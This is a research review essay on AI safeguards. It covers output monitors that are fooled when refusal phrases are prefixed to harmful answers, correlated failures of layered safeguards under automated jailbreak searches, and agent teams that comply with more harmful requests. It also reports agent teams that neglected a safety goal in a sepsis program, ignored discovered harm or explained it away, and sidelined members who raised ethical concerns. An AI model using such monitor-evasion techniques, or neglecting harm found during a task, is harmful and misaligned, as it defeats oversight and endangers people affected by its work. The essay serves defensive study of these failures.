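Developers often train output monitors on refusals from aligned models and harmful answers from unaligned ones. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used training set of this sort, WildGuardMix. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". A monitor trained on these data can learn to treat an answer with refusal wording as harmless, even if harmful content follows.

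To test for this, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal phrase to harmful answers and changed nothing else. They tried three phrases on each answer. At least one phrase changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.7% of the harmful answers, compared with 0.7% for three neutral sentences. WildGuard had originally caught only 67.4% of these answers, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Two monitors trained on Aegis2, which has more varied examples of safe replies, lost only about 5%, close to their rates with neutral sentences.

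Across nine monitors from six families, smaller versions were generally more vulnerable than larger ones. In the seven monitors not trained on Aegis2-derived data, switching off a small set of internal components cut the average rate from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining and barely changed ordinary accuracy.

Feng and colleagues tested single answers, but their finding matters for pipelines that combine several models' outputs. If an aligned model refuses and an unaligned one complies, the combined text may contain both the refusal and the harmful content, and the refusal could make an output monitor less likely to flag the text. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

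### Chat monitors on professional tasks

Monitors built for chat also do badly when the harm is one detail of a long work assignment. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) contains 275 harmful tasks for AI agents, set in occupations such as law, finance and health care. One asks for a legal memo that plays down a client's legal risks. A smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard than Karne's detected 50.5% of the tasks when given a policy written for this benchmark. Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%.

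General-purpose language models can recognise most of the harmful tasks. When Zhou and colleagues gave three of these models the same instructions along with definitions of the risk categories, the models identified between 88% and 92% of the harmful ones. Yet GPT-5-mini, which identified 88% as a judge, behaved unsafely on 56% of the tasks as the agent. In this setting, a general model with a well-written screening prompt may be a better monitor than a specialised one, though it would cost more to run.

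Two later papers report similar results. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested monitors on computer tasks whose harm is spread over several steps. The best monitor flagged only 27% of them, even when given all the steps. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored monitors on full records of agents' actions using F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Qwen3Guard scored 19 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 scored 16. A small general model not specially trained as a monitor scored 63, and training it on examples of agents' actions raised its score to 83.

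The SafePro recall and accuracy figures don't separate the tasks an agent would carry out from those it would decline. Karne's results give reason to expect lower recall on the tasks agents carry out, but the SafePro figures can't confirm this.

### What a backup monitor is worth

A developer could reasonably object that a monitor can still be useful when it flags requests the model already refuses, because refusals sometimes fail and developers replace and retrain their models. In the example at the start, the monitor blocks only 30 requests that the model would have answered. If the model stopped refusing entirely, the same monitor would block 850 requests and let through 150 instead of 1,000.

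Karne's data support this objection for plainly worded requests. The text monitors flagged between 74% and 99% of the direct and blunt ones, so they would stop most of those even if Gemma answered every request. Some of the refusals Karne counted may also be less reliable than they look. Eight refusals in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that complies up to about 31% of the time, so a monitor's flag on such a request is still useful.

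In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), the robot-control model π0.5 completed at least 95% of its tasks even when the instruction stated a harmful purpose, so monitors had no refusals to duplicate. They flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the harm bluntly, and all of these flags added protection because the robot would otherwise have gone ahead. Most monitors flagged no more than 2% of the instructions that only implied harm. Such monitors catch blunt requests far more reliably than indirect ones, whatever model they protect.

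Refusals more often weaken through fine-tuning, which can happen even when the training examples are harmless. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) adapted two small open models to tasks such as mathematics and answering questions. The models' average rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the model and benchmark. Llama Guard 4, a possible backup, missed under 7% of the harmful prompts on two benchmarks but 54% on a third, so its value depends heavily on the requests it receives.

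Monitors gave a modest gain in agent tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless coding tasks and then gave them harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 19.9% to 3.2%. Adding either of two monitors raised Llama's rate to 12.2%. Gemini's rose to 11.8% with one monitor and 26.9% with the other. The monitors restored much of the refusal that fine-tuning had removed, but the model and monitor together still failed to stop most of the harmful tasks.

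A backup monitor also has to keep working when an update weakens the model it protects. A monitor that reads only the text of requests will give the same verdicts after the update, but one that reads the model's internal representations may not. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues found in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that very small shifts in those representations could reduce a classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The classifier's confidence fell by only 14% on average, so an operator watching for unusually uncertain verdicts might not notice the failure.

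Most changes to a model will weaken its refusals without removing them, and the monitor's value then depends on which requests the model starts answering first. In the example, the monitor flags 820 of the 900 refused requests, or 91%. If fine-tuning made the model answer a random 100 of those 900, the monitor would catch about 91 of them. If the model instead started with the requests it had barely refused before, which in Karne's data tend to be the less explicit ones, the monitor would probably catch far fewer. A developer can check by remeasuring the monitor's recall on answered requests after each update.

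## Seven safeguards around one model: do they fail together?

A backup monitor is an example of defence in depth, the practice of using several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Nuclear plant operators use it, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety.

Stacking safeguards helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%, and a third such safeguard cuts that to 0.1%. But if all three miss the same 10%, the extra two add only cost and false alarms. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried to measure whether seven common safeguards fail on different inputs.

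### What engineers learned from redundant software

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write the same program from one specification, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts. The paper also describes a newer experiment with code written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

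Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, explain that some inputs are harder than others for everybody, so even programs written in complete isolation tend to fail on the hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call claims of independent failure "rarely (if ever) correct", but add that systems built from several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions.

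For two safeguards that judge the same input and miss harmful requests at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate of joint failure is

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and positive if they tend to coincide. The product $p_1p_2$ is the rate we would expect if the misses were independent, and the rest is the excess due to overlap.

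With $p_1=p_2=0.10$ and $\rho=0$, both safeguards miss 1% of harmful requests. With $\rho=0.5$ they miss

$$0.01+0.5\times0.09=0.055$$

or 5.5%. That is more than five times what the simple multiplication promised, but it is still a good deal better than the 10% that one safeguard would miss alone. In this example the added safeguard is worthless only when $\rho=1$.

Shared causes of failure also limit how much adding safeguards can help. Engineers often model such failures in redundant components with Fleming's beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. For AI guardrails, *SAGE* (2026) derives that more layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of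 failures that have a common cause. If 2% of harmful requests defeat every safeguard for the same reason, a stack of twenty will miss at least 2%.

### Three measurements that people confuse

Applying the formula requires a value for $\rho$, and Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that there are three different things a tester might measure.

Asking whether safeguards fail together can mean asking three different questions. The first is whether testers can get the same behaviours, meaning the harmful aims in the test set, past each safeguard. Testers search for a prompt that gets past safeguard A, search separately for one that gets past safeguard B, and compare the behaviours on which they succeeded. The second is whether A and B miss the same input, which testers check by giving both identical prompts. The formula describes this second case. The third is how much gets through the whole stack when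 testers search against all of it at once.

Two filters can fail on all the same behaviours without ever failing on the same request. Suppose one blocks every request in English and the other blocks every request in any other language. Testers can elicit every behaviour past either filter by using a language it allows, but the two together block every request.

Results on shared inputs aren't enough to predict what the stack will do either. If two safeguards jointly miss 1% of a fixed set of prompts, someone who can test prompts on the assembled stack will keep looking for more like that 1%. The safeguards may also interfere with each other once connected, because some change the text that the model and later safeguards receive.

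### The seven safeguards and the control

Two of the safeguards in the study are filters that measure how unusual a prompt looks, one by its likelihood and one by anomalies in its tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Two others are probes that read the protected model's activations, at an early layer and a middle layer. Another is a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checks both the prompt and the answer.

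The other two safeguards don't block anything themselves. A refusal-priming prompt adds text that encourages the protected model to refuse. A perturbation aggregator makes several slightly altered copies of the user's prompt, has the model answer each, and returns an answer from the larger group, either the refusals or the non-refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put these safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, then repeated this with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. For each of 100 behaviours, an automated search looked for a prompt that passed the safeguard and drew a harmful answer. They ran every search three times. A grading model judged each distinct answer five times, and the majority verdict counted.

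They also ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. Any two of these runs succeed on many of the same behaviours simply because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. The correlations between the runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.62. If two safeguards share a weakness, their failures should be more closely correlated than this baseline.

### Pairs that fail together because they do nothing

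On Vicuna, the correlations between safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model. These figures are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because no pair stands out from the control. The highest correlation was only 0.026 above the control's average, while the control's three values spanned a range of 0.094. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Littlewood and colleagues described the same effect of difficulty in software.

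The safeguards were clearly not independent, since 0.62 is far from zero. But the result is weak evidence about whether their methods complement each other, because most of them barely worked. Undefended Vicuna's harmful compliance rate was 74%. With the refusal-priming prompt, either filter or either probe, the rate was between 72% and 75%, so comparing two of these safeguards mostly meant comparing undefended Vicuna with itself.

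Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, which were the final prompts from one full set of searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them. The two safeguards' failures therefore had a correlation of 1, the highest possible, even though all they had in common was that they blocked nothing.

A safeguard can also block many prompts but add little protection. With Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet the outcomes still correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, much like the requests that Karne's monitors caught.

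The guard model was the exception on Vicuna. It blocked 786 of the 800 shared prompts, and in its own searches it cut harmful compliance from 74% to 3%. Its failures had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11 with those of the other safeguards, which might suggest that it covers quite different ground. It doesn't. When one safeguard rarely fails and another usually does, the correlation can't be large. For the guard model and the likelihood filter, with failure rates of 3% and 72%, the maximum is

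$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times0.28}{0.72\times0.97}}\approx0.11$$

The measured value was also 0.11. Nearly every behaviour that got past the guard model also got past the filter, so the filter added almost no protection.

### The assembled stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict the stack's failures by counting the behaviours on which every safeguard failed. The table compares that prediction with the results of direct searches against the combined safeguards, using 300 attempts per row.

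| Safeguards | Best member alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Vicuna, both filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Vicuna, middle-layer probe and refusal priming | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Vicuna, anomaly filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Llama 2, six without the guard model | 5% | 1% | 6% |

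The assembled safeguards did worse than predicted, except in the full stack, where there was too little harmful compliance to compare. Multiplying the six separate rates on Vicuna, as if the failures were independent, would have given an even more optimistic prediction of 14%. The six together did beat the best single safeguard by about seven points, so combining them helped there, but none of the four pairs beat its better member.

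Some pairs did slightly worse than their better member, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a system that fails only when both of its channels fail can't be less reliable than either one. But that rule applies to a fixed set of inputs and to channels that don't affect each other. Here each stack faced its own search, so the inputs differed, and some safeguards changed the model's behaviour.

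The full stack's main problem was that it refused harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of them with no safeguards and between 8 and 39 with a single safeguard. Across all the single-safeguard tests, it refused 60 different prompts at least once. With the full stack it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused under any single safeguard. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. On 400 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark, the stack refused 398.

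The guard model alone let through 9 of 300 harmful attempts and refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards stopped two more harmful attempts, a difference that could easily be chance, and raised the number of harmless prompts refused to 83, which is too many for any product.

### Another search, another ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested the safeguards on Vicuna with a different automated search. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the original search.

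| Safeguard on Vicuna | Harmful compliance, large search | Harmful compliance, small search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |

The guard model did much worse against the small search, letting through 19% instead of 3%. A smaller budget can't explain that, since it should have made the search weaker. In this test, 81% of the attempts against the guard model failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard model made very little difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% when they say it is still useful.

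The refusal-priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. It was useless against the large search but was the most effective safeguard against the small one, although a small search with more attempts might have beaten it too. A tester who used only one of the searches would have kept one of these safeguards and discarded the other.

This is a stronger argument for layering than the pairwise correlations are. Safeguards that look redundant under one kind of test may make up for each other's failures under another. But layering can also make a system refuse more harmless prompts. The refusal-priming prompt alone raised refusals of these from 8% to 39%.

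### How much weight the study can bear

Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are very small by current standards. The tests used single messages, one set of behaviours and two automated searches that could not switch strategy as a person would. The 95% intervals for the pairwise correlations had a median width of 0.34, so real differences between pairs could have gone unnoticed.

The control was even less stable on Llama 2. Its three correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too scattered to use for comparison. Llama 2 gave harmful answers on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, so a few changes can move a correlation a lot. After two runs, the only value was 0.50, and no pair exceeded it, so the result seemed to confirm the Vicuna finding. The third run added the two lower values, and the result no longer supported that finding.

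This approach gives the least information about the strongest safeguards, because a safeguard that almost never fails produces too few failures to correlate with anything. We can't use it to learn much about the stacks around today's leading models unless somebody finds a test that those stacks sometimes fail.

The finding that predictions are too optimistic also calls for caution, because the study's first version, from August 2026, found the opposite. Separate tests predicted that the six safeguards other than the guard model would together let through 19%, but the assembled stack let through nothing. The November revision calibrated the safeguards on outside data and gave every search its own random seed, and the result reversed. Both versions still found that separate tests predict the stack's performance badly, and both found the excess of false refusals.

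### When another layer is worth adding

Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. That is hard to do with several safeguards of the same kind, and pairing monitors barely helped in Karne's tests.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides better evidence that different methods can help. Yang tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

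Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. That implies a $\rho$ of about 0.43, so the worked example with $\rho=0.5$ is fairly realistic for two language models. The rule list missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the list and one of those judges both missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, almost exactly what we would expect if their errors were independent.

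Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the safeguards' separate miss rates. Two judges came to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and a judge with the rule list to between 1.9 and 2.1. (These figures count an action as missed if a safeguard passed it to a human instead of blocking it.) Using judges from different companies didn't help noticeably. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek came to about 1.3 layers, no better than two judges from the same company.

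Yang also found that a safeguard's own score poorly predicts how much it adds to other safeguards. An extra set of rules for cloud computing lowered the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counted the same way, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The original list caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, summed over the four possible groups of three, while adding the fourth judge caught 22.

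However, Yang's statistical tests could not establish that the rule list and the judges were independent, only that any overlap was too small to detect. On a collection of cloud and infrastructure tasks, the rule list missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked. A safeguard that weak adds little protection, even if its errors differ from those of the other safeguards. On risky code from another research team, where every safeguard missed most cases, the errors of the rule list and a judge were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

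None of Yang's actions came from somebody trying to get past the safeguards, either. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work in which testers defeated a whole pipeline one stage at a time. A rule list is probably an easy stage to defeat, because anyone who learns the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Against that person, a rule list and one judge together protect no better than the judge alone.

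## Teams of agents built from an aligned model, with and without an unaligned member

A team of four aligned models can be less safe than one such model, even though each member could refuse a harmful request or object to another's work. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two four-member teams with a single model on four benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither team did better than the single model on any benchmark, and both did far worse on two.

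### The two teams

Every member is a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and receives the user's request. The members differ only in their role prompts, the standing instructions that describe each member's job.

The first team is a chain. A Solver, instructed to commit to a specific answer and not hedge, writes a complete answer. A Verifier lists its errors, a Corrector fixes them, and a Decider reads the earlier work and gives the final answer. The second team is a hierarchy. Three Analysers each work on the request without access to the others' work, and a Synthesiser compares their analyses and decides the final answer.

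Chen and colleagues wrote these roles for exam questions. The Verifier checks things like the algebra and the units, and one of the Analysers works by eliminating options. Their role descriptions include no duty to consider whether a request is harmful.

### When every member is aligned

| Benchmark | What the grader counts | Single model | Chain | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Compliance | 59.1% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
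| JailbreakBench | Compliance | 44.0% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| OR-Bench, toxic requests | Compliance | 21.4% | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful answers | 17.0% | 17.6% | 19.5% |

Across 159 HarmBench requests, the chain gave only one more harmful answer than the single model, and the hierarchy gave four more. The scoring rule may explain part of the contrast with StrongReject. HarmBench's grader judges whether the final answer is harmful, while the other three benchmarks count any answer that complies as a failure. A vague or useless answer can therefore fail on StrongReject but pass on HarmBench.

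Some evidence suggests that the chain produces such answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the safety training from all four members, the chain gave harmful answers to 54.7% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 73.0% for one unaligned model. Refusals are unlikely to explain the drop, so the chain probably garbled some answers. But the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because OR-Bench also counts compliance and the teams did only three to six points worse there. Grading the same answers under both rules would help settle this.

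The role prompts probably matter too. A model told to solve a problem and commit to an answer may be less likely to refuse. The teams also refused fewer harmless requests. On the safe prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark, the chain refused 6.8% and the hierarchy 5.6%, compared with 12.8% for the single model. This suggests that the roles made Qwen more likely to answer requests in general.

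Other work supports this explanation. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that models refuse the same content under some task framings but not others. A role can also increase refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%.

The third possible cause is message passing. A Corrector receives a request with an answer already attached, and it may improve a harmful draft that it would have refused to write. In the hierarchy, the Synthesiser can use whichever analysis complied. If each Analyser complied with 59% of the StrongReject requests, and their refusals were unrelated, at least one would comply with

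$$1-(1-0.59)^3\approx 93\%$$

of them. The real figure is probably lower, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents starting a software project together, 18 of which chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code. That similarity also makes copies poor checks on one another, since a reviewer is likely to miss what the writer missed.

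Chen and colleagues introduced the role prompts and the message passing together, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Giving a single model the Solver's prompt would show the effect of that prompt alone.

### Where the unaligned member sits

Chen and colleagues then replaced one member at a time with a copy of Qwen3-8B that had its refusal behaviour removed, keeping the role prompts the same. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that ended in a harmful answer.

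| Unaligned member | What it receives besides the request | What it writes | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain:** none | | | 17.6% |
| Solver | Nothing | The first full answer | 42.8% |
| Verifier | The Solver's answer | A list of errors | 19.5% |
| Corrector | The answer and the list of errors | A repaired answer | 20.8% |
| Decider | The earlier members' work | The final answer | 18.9% |
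| **Hierarchy:** none | | | 19.5% |
| First Analyser | Nothing | One of three analyses | 27.0% |
| Second Analyser | Nothing | One of three analyses | 22.6% |
| Third Analyser | Nothing | One of three analyses | 25.8% |
| Synthesiser | The three analyses | The final answer | 52.8% |

In the chain, the unaligned Solver did by far the most damage, even though three aligned models handled its answer afterwards. The rate was 54.7% with all four members unaligned, so using aligned models for the last three lowered it by only about 12 points.

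An unaligned Decider made almost no difference, while an unaligned Synthesiser had the largest effect of all. This is odd, because both write the answer that the user receives. Chen and colleagues don't explain the contrast. I think the Decider receives one answer that other members have already checked and usually passes it on, even if it is a refusal. The Synthesiser has to compose an answer from three analyses, and an unaligned one may write the harmful answer even when all three Analysers refuse.

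Each row comes from a single run. With 159 requests, a rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the table isn't precise enough to rank the Verifier, Corrector and Decider. The effects of the Solver and the Synthesiser are much too large to be explained by this sampling error.

Testing with only one unaligned agent at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Making the Verifier, Corrector or Decider unaligned on its own raised the rate by one to three percentage points. With two unaligned members, the rate was 22.0% or 25.2%, depending on the pair. With all three unaligned, it was 40.9%, which is 23 points above the fully aligned chain, although the Solver was still aligned.

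Adding more aligned members didn't reduce the effect. In teams of two to eight, one unaligned member as Solver or Synthesiser raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 to 33 percentage points, with no clear trend as teams grew. A seven-member chain with an unaligned Solver gave harmful answers to 49.1% of the requests.

However, an unaligned Synthesiser left the hierarchy's compliance on JailbreakBench unchanged at 89% and raised it by less than two points on StrongReject, where the fully aligned team already complied with most requests.

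An earlier study of ordinary errors, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), found that hierarchies were the most resilient structure. Faulty members reduced a hierarchy's performance by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Chen's hierarchy would also look fairly resilient if a tester made only the Analysers unaligned.

### Training the members together

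Chen and colleagues tried to repair the teams by training every member on the outcome of the team's work. The team tries each request up to eight times. An attempt at a harmful request succeeds if the final answer is harmless, and an attempt at an ordinary exam question succeeds if the answer is correct, so a team can't succeed by refusing everything. A member's message counts as a good example only if the attempt succeeded and the message itself was acceptable. A harmful draft therefore doesn't count as a good example, even if a later member removes the harm.

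Each member learns from pairs of good and bad messages by adjusting an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The members then reconcile their adapters. In simplified form, each round has three steps:

$$x_i\leftarrow\arg\min_x\left\{f_i(x)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert x-(z-u_i)\rVert^2\right\}$$

$$z\leftarrow\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i+u_i),\qquad u_i\leftarrow u_i+x_i-z$$

Here $f_i$ is member $i$'s training loss, $x_i$ is its adapter and $z$ is the shared adapter. The penalty, with strength $\rho$, limits how far a member moves in one round. The term $u_i$ accumulates the difference between the member's adapter and the shared one, so a persistent difference affects later rounds. This method, called ADMM, lets members train on separate machines without pooling their data.

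The table gives results before and after this training.

| Team | HarmBench, harmful answers | StrongReject, compliance | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, all aligned | 17.6% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 50.2% | 6.8% → 8.8% | 83.0% → 82.8% |
| Chain, unaligned Solver | 42.8% → 25.2% | 91.7% → 54.0% | 6.4% → 10.4% | 81.2% → 81.4% |
| Hierarchy, all aligned | 19.5% → 17.6% | 86.6% → 78.9% | 5.6% → 5.2% | 81.2% → 81.0% |
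| Hierarchy, unaligned Synthesiser | 52.8% → 26.4% | 88.2% → 44.1% | 8.4% → 13.6% | 80.4% → 80.8% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 26.4%" on HarmBench is in percentage points. The training halved the rate in the hierarchy, from 52.8% to 26.4%, which is still well above the single aligned model's 17.0%. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests rose by four to five percentage points in the teams with an unaligned member.

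Conventional training on pooled data gave similar results, but training the members without reconciling their adapters lowered the chain's rate only from 42.8% to 41.5%, and the hierarchy's from 52.8% to 34.6%. Averaging the adapters without the $u_i$ term was no better.

The training also did little for the fully aligned hierarchy, which still complied with 79% of StrongReject requests. This may be because the method needs both successful and failed attempts at the same request, and a team that seldom gives an answer the training counts as harmful would supply few such pairs. In a three-member chain with an unaligned Solver, the improvement on HarmBench was only 3.1 points.

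A bigger limitation is that Chen and colleagues trained the unaligned member along with the others, so some of the repair may come from restoring that member's safety training. The experiment doesn't show that aligned members can learn to contain one whose weights the team's developers can't change, such as a model rented from another company. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) describes an earlier form of joint safety training for two agents, one that answers the user and one that gives it feedback. That method also requires control over both agents.

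### Diffusion of responsibility

Safety can also get worse in a team when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software projects to single Claude agents and to teams of one project manager and eight coders running the same model. One project was a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

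Those goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating each one cost $4,000. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,080 per patient across all 100, before any spending on the others.

Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second project, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's general capability and its result on one project are therefore poor guides to how a team of its copies will do on another.

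Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Each coder worked on its own module. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another member.

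To estimate how much this mattered, Srinivasan and colleagues used a regression. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team on the sepsis project. After they controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 3.9 points:

$$\frac{24.1-3.9}{24.1}\approx 84\%$$

On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. The 84% isn't a causal estimate, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them. The language model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

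Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26.4 points on average, enough to match a single agent. On the recommender, though, a safety lead alone closed only 1.5 points of a 12.4-point gap. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead together with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the sepsis score by 31.8 points and the recommender score by 8.5.

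The lead's authority may distinguish it from a reviewer. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers in similar teams ran existing tests and approved work without looking for conflicts. In simulated consulting firms, the other agents did not respond to those that raised ethical concerns, then dropped them from later emails. The agents that had kept working produced the final proposal.

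These firms refused less often than a single consultant, but that accounted for less than half of the difference in their ethics scores. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher alone than in a firm. With all refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 78% of the original. The content of the answers clearly got worse in the firms, unlike in Chen's HarmBench results for fully aligned teams.

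A group can overlook what one member knows even without an ethical dispute. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with each decisive fact known to only one member. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An aligned member that notices a danger may have the same difficulty persuading the rest.

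### From Qwen3-8B to frontier models

Small open models are useful for this research because anyone can remove their safety training, put the altered copy in each position on the team and run hundreds of requests cheaply. Chen's results show that position can matter a great deal and that aligned reviewers may not stop a harmful draft. The rates are unlikely to carry over to models with far stronger safety training, since Qwen3-8B complied with 59% of StrongReject requests on its own. The even smaller Qwen3-4B gave similar results, but that is little evidence of how those models would behave.

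Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested the same team structures with six models. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of harmful browser tasks alone and 40% in one team that split the work among specialists. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% on these tasks in every structure. GPT-5.4's results varied more on desktop tasks, where it completed five of the 44 harmful ones alone (11.4%) and between three and seven in teams (6.8% to 15.9%).

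The safest structure also varied. With GPT-4o on browser tasks, a team whose members all knew the full goal and communicated directly completed 7% of the harmful tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent and 16% for a chain. On harmful coding tasks, the chain completed 42.5% and the single agent 9.4%. A developer who picked a structure from Chen's results, or from either of these environments alone, could easily pick the wrong one for another product.

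Stronger models may resist plainly harmful requests in a team and still neglect a safety goal that isn't assigned to any one agent, as Mythos Preview did on the sepsis project. Newer models don't reliably fix this. Shen and colleagues found that the sepsis gap had almost disappeared with Opus 4.5, but Srinivasan and colleagues, using a differently organised team, found large gaps with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Most of the evidence comes from Claude models. Shen and colleagues saw no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, one of which struggled to follow the team's procedures.

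None of these studies put a model without safety training into a team of frontier models. In the nearest test, Shen and colleagues prompted some members of a Claude team to ignore ethics, and found that ethics scores rose with the share of members that had ordinary prompts. The members told to ignore ethics still had their safety training. A frontier team might refuse an unaligned Solver's draft more often than Qwen did, but if it didn't refuse, its Corrector could also fix the draft's mistakes much better.

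## Requests divided among several calls or sub-agents

Every member of Chen's teams received the user's full request. In many other scaffolds, a sub-agent receives only its own piece of the work, and it can't refuse a harmful request that it doesn't recognise as harmful. An agent told to export a customer table can't tell a routine backup from a theft if its instructions don't mention where the table will end up.

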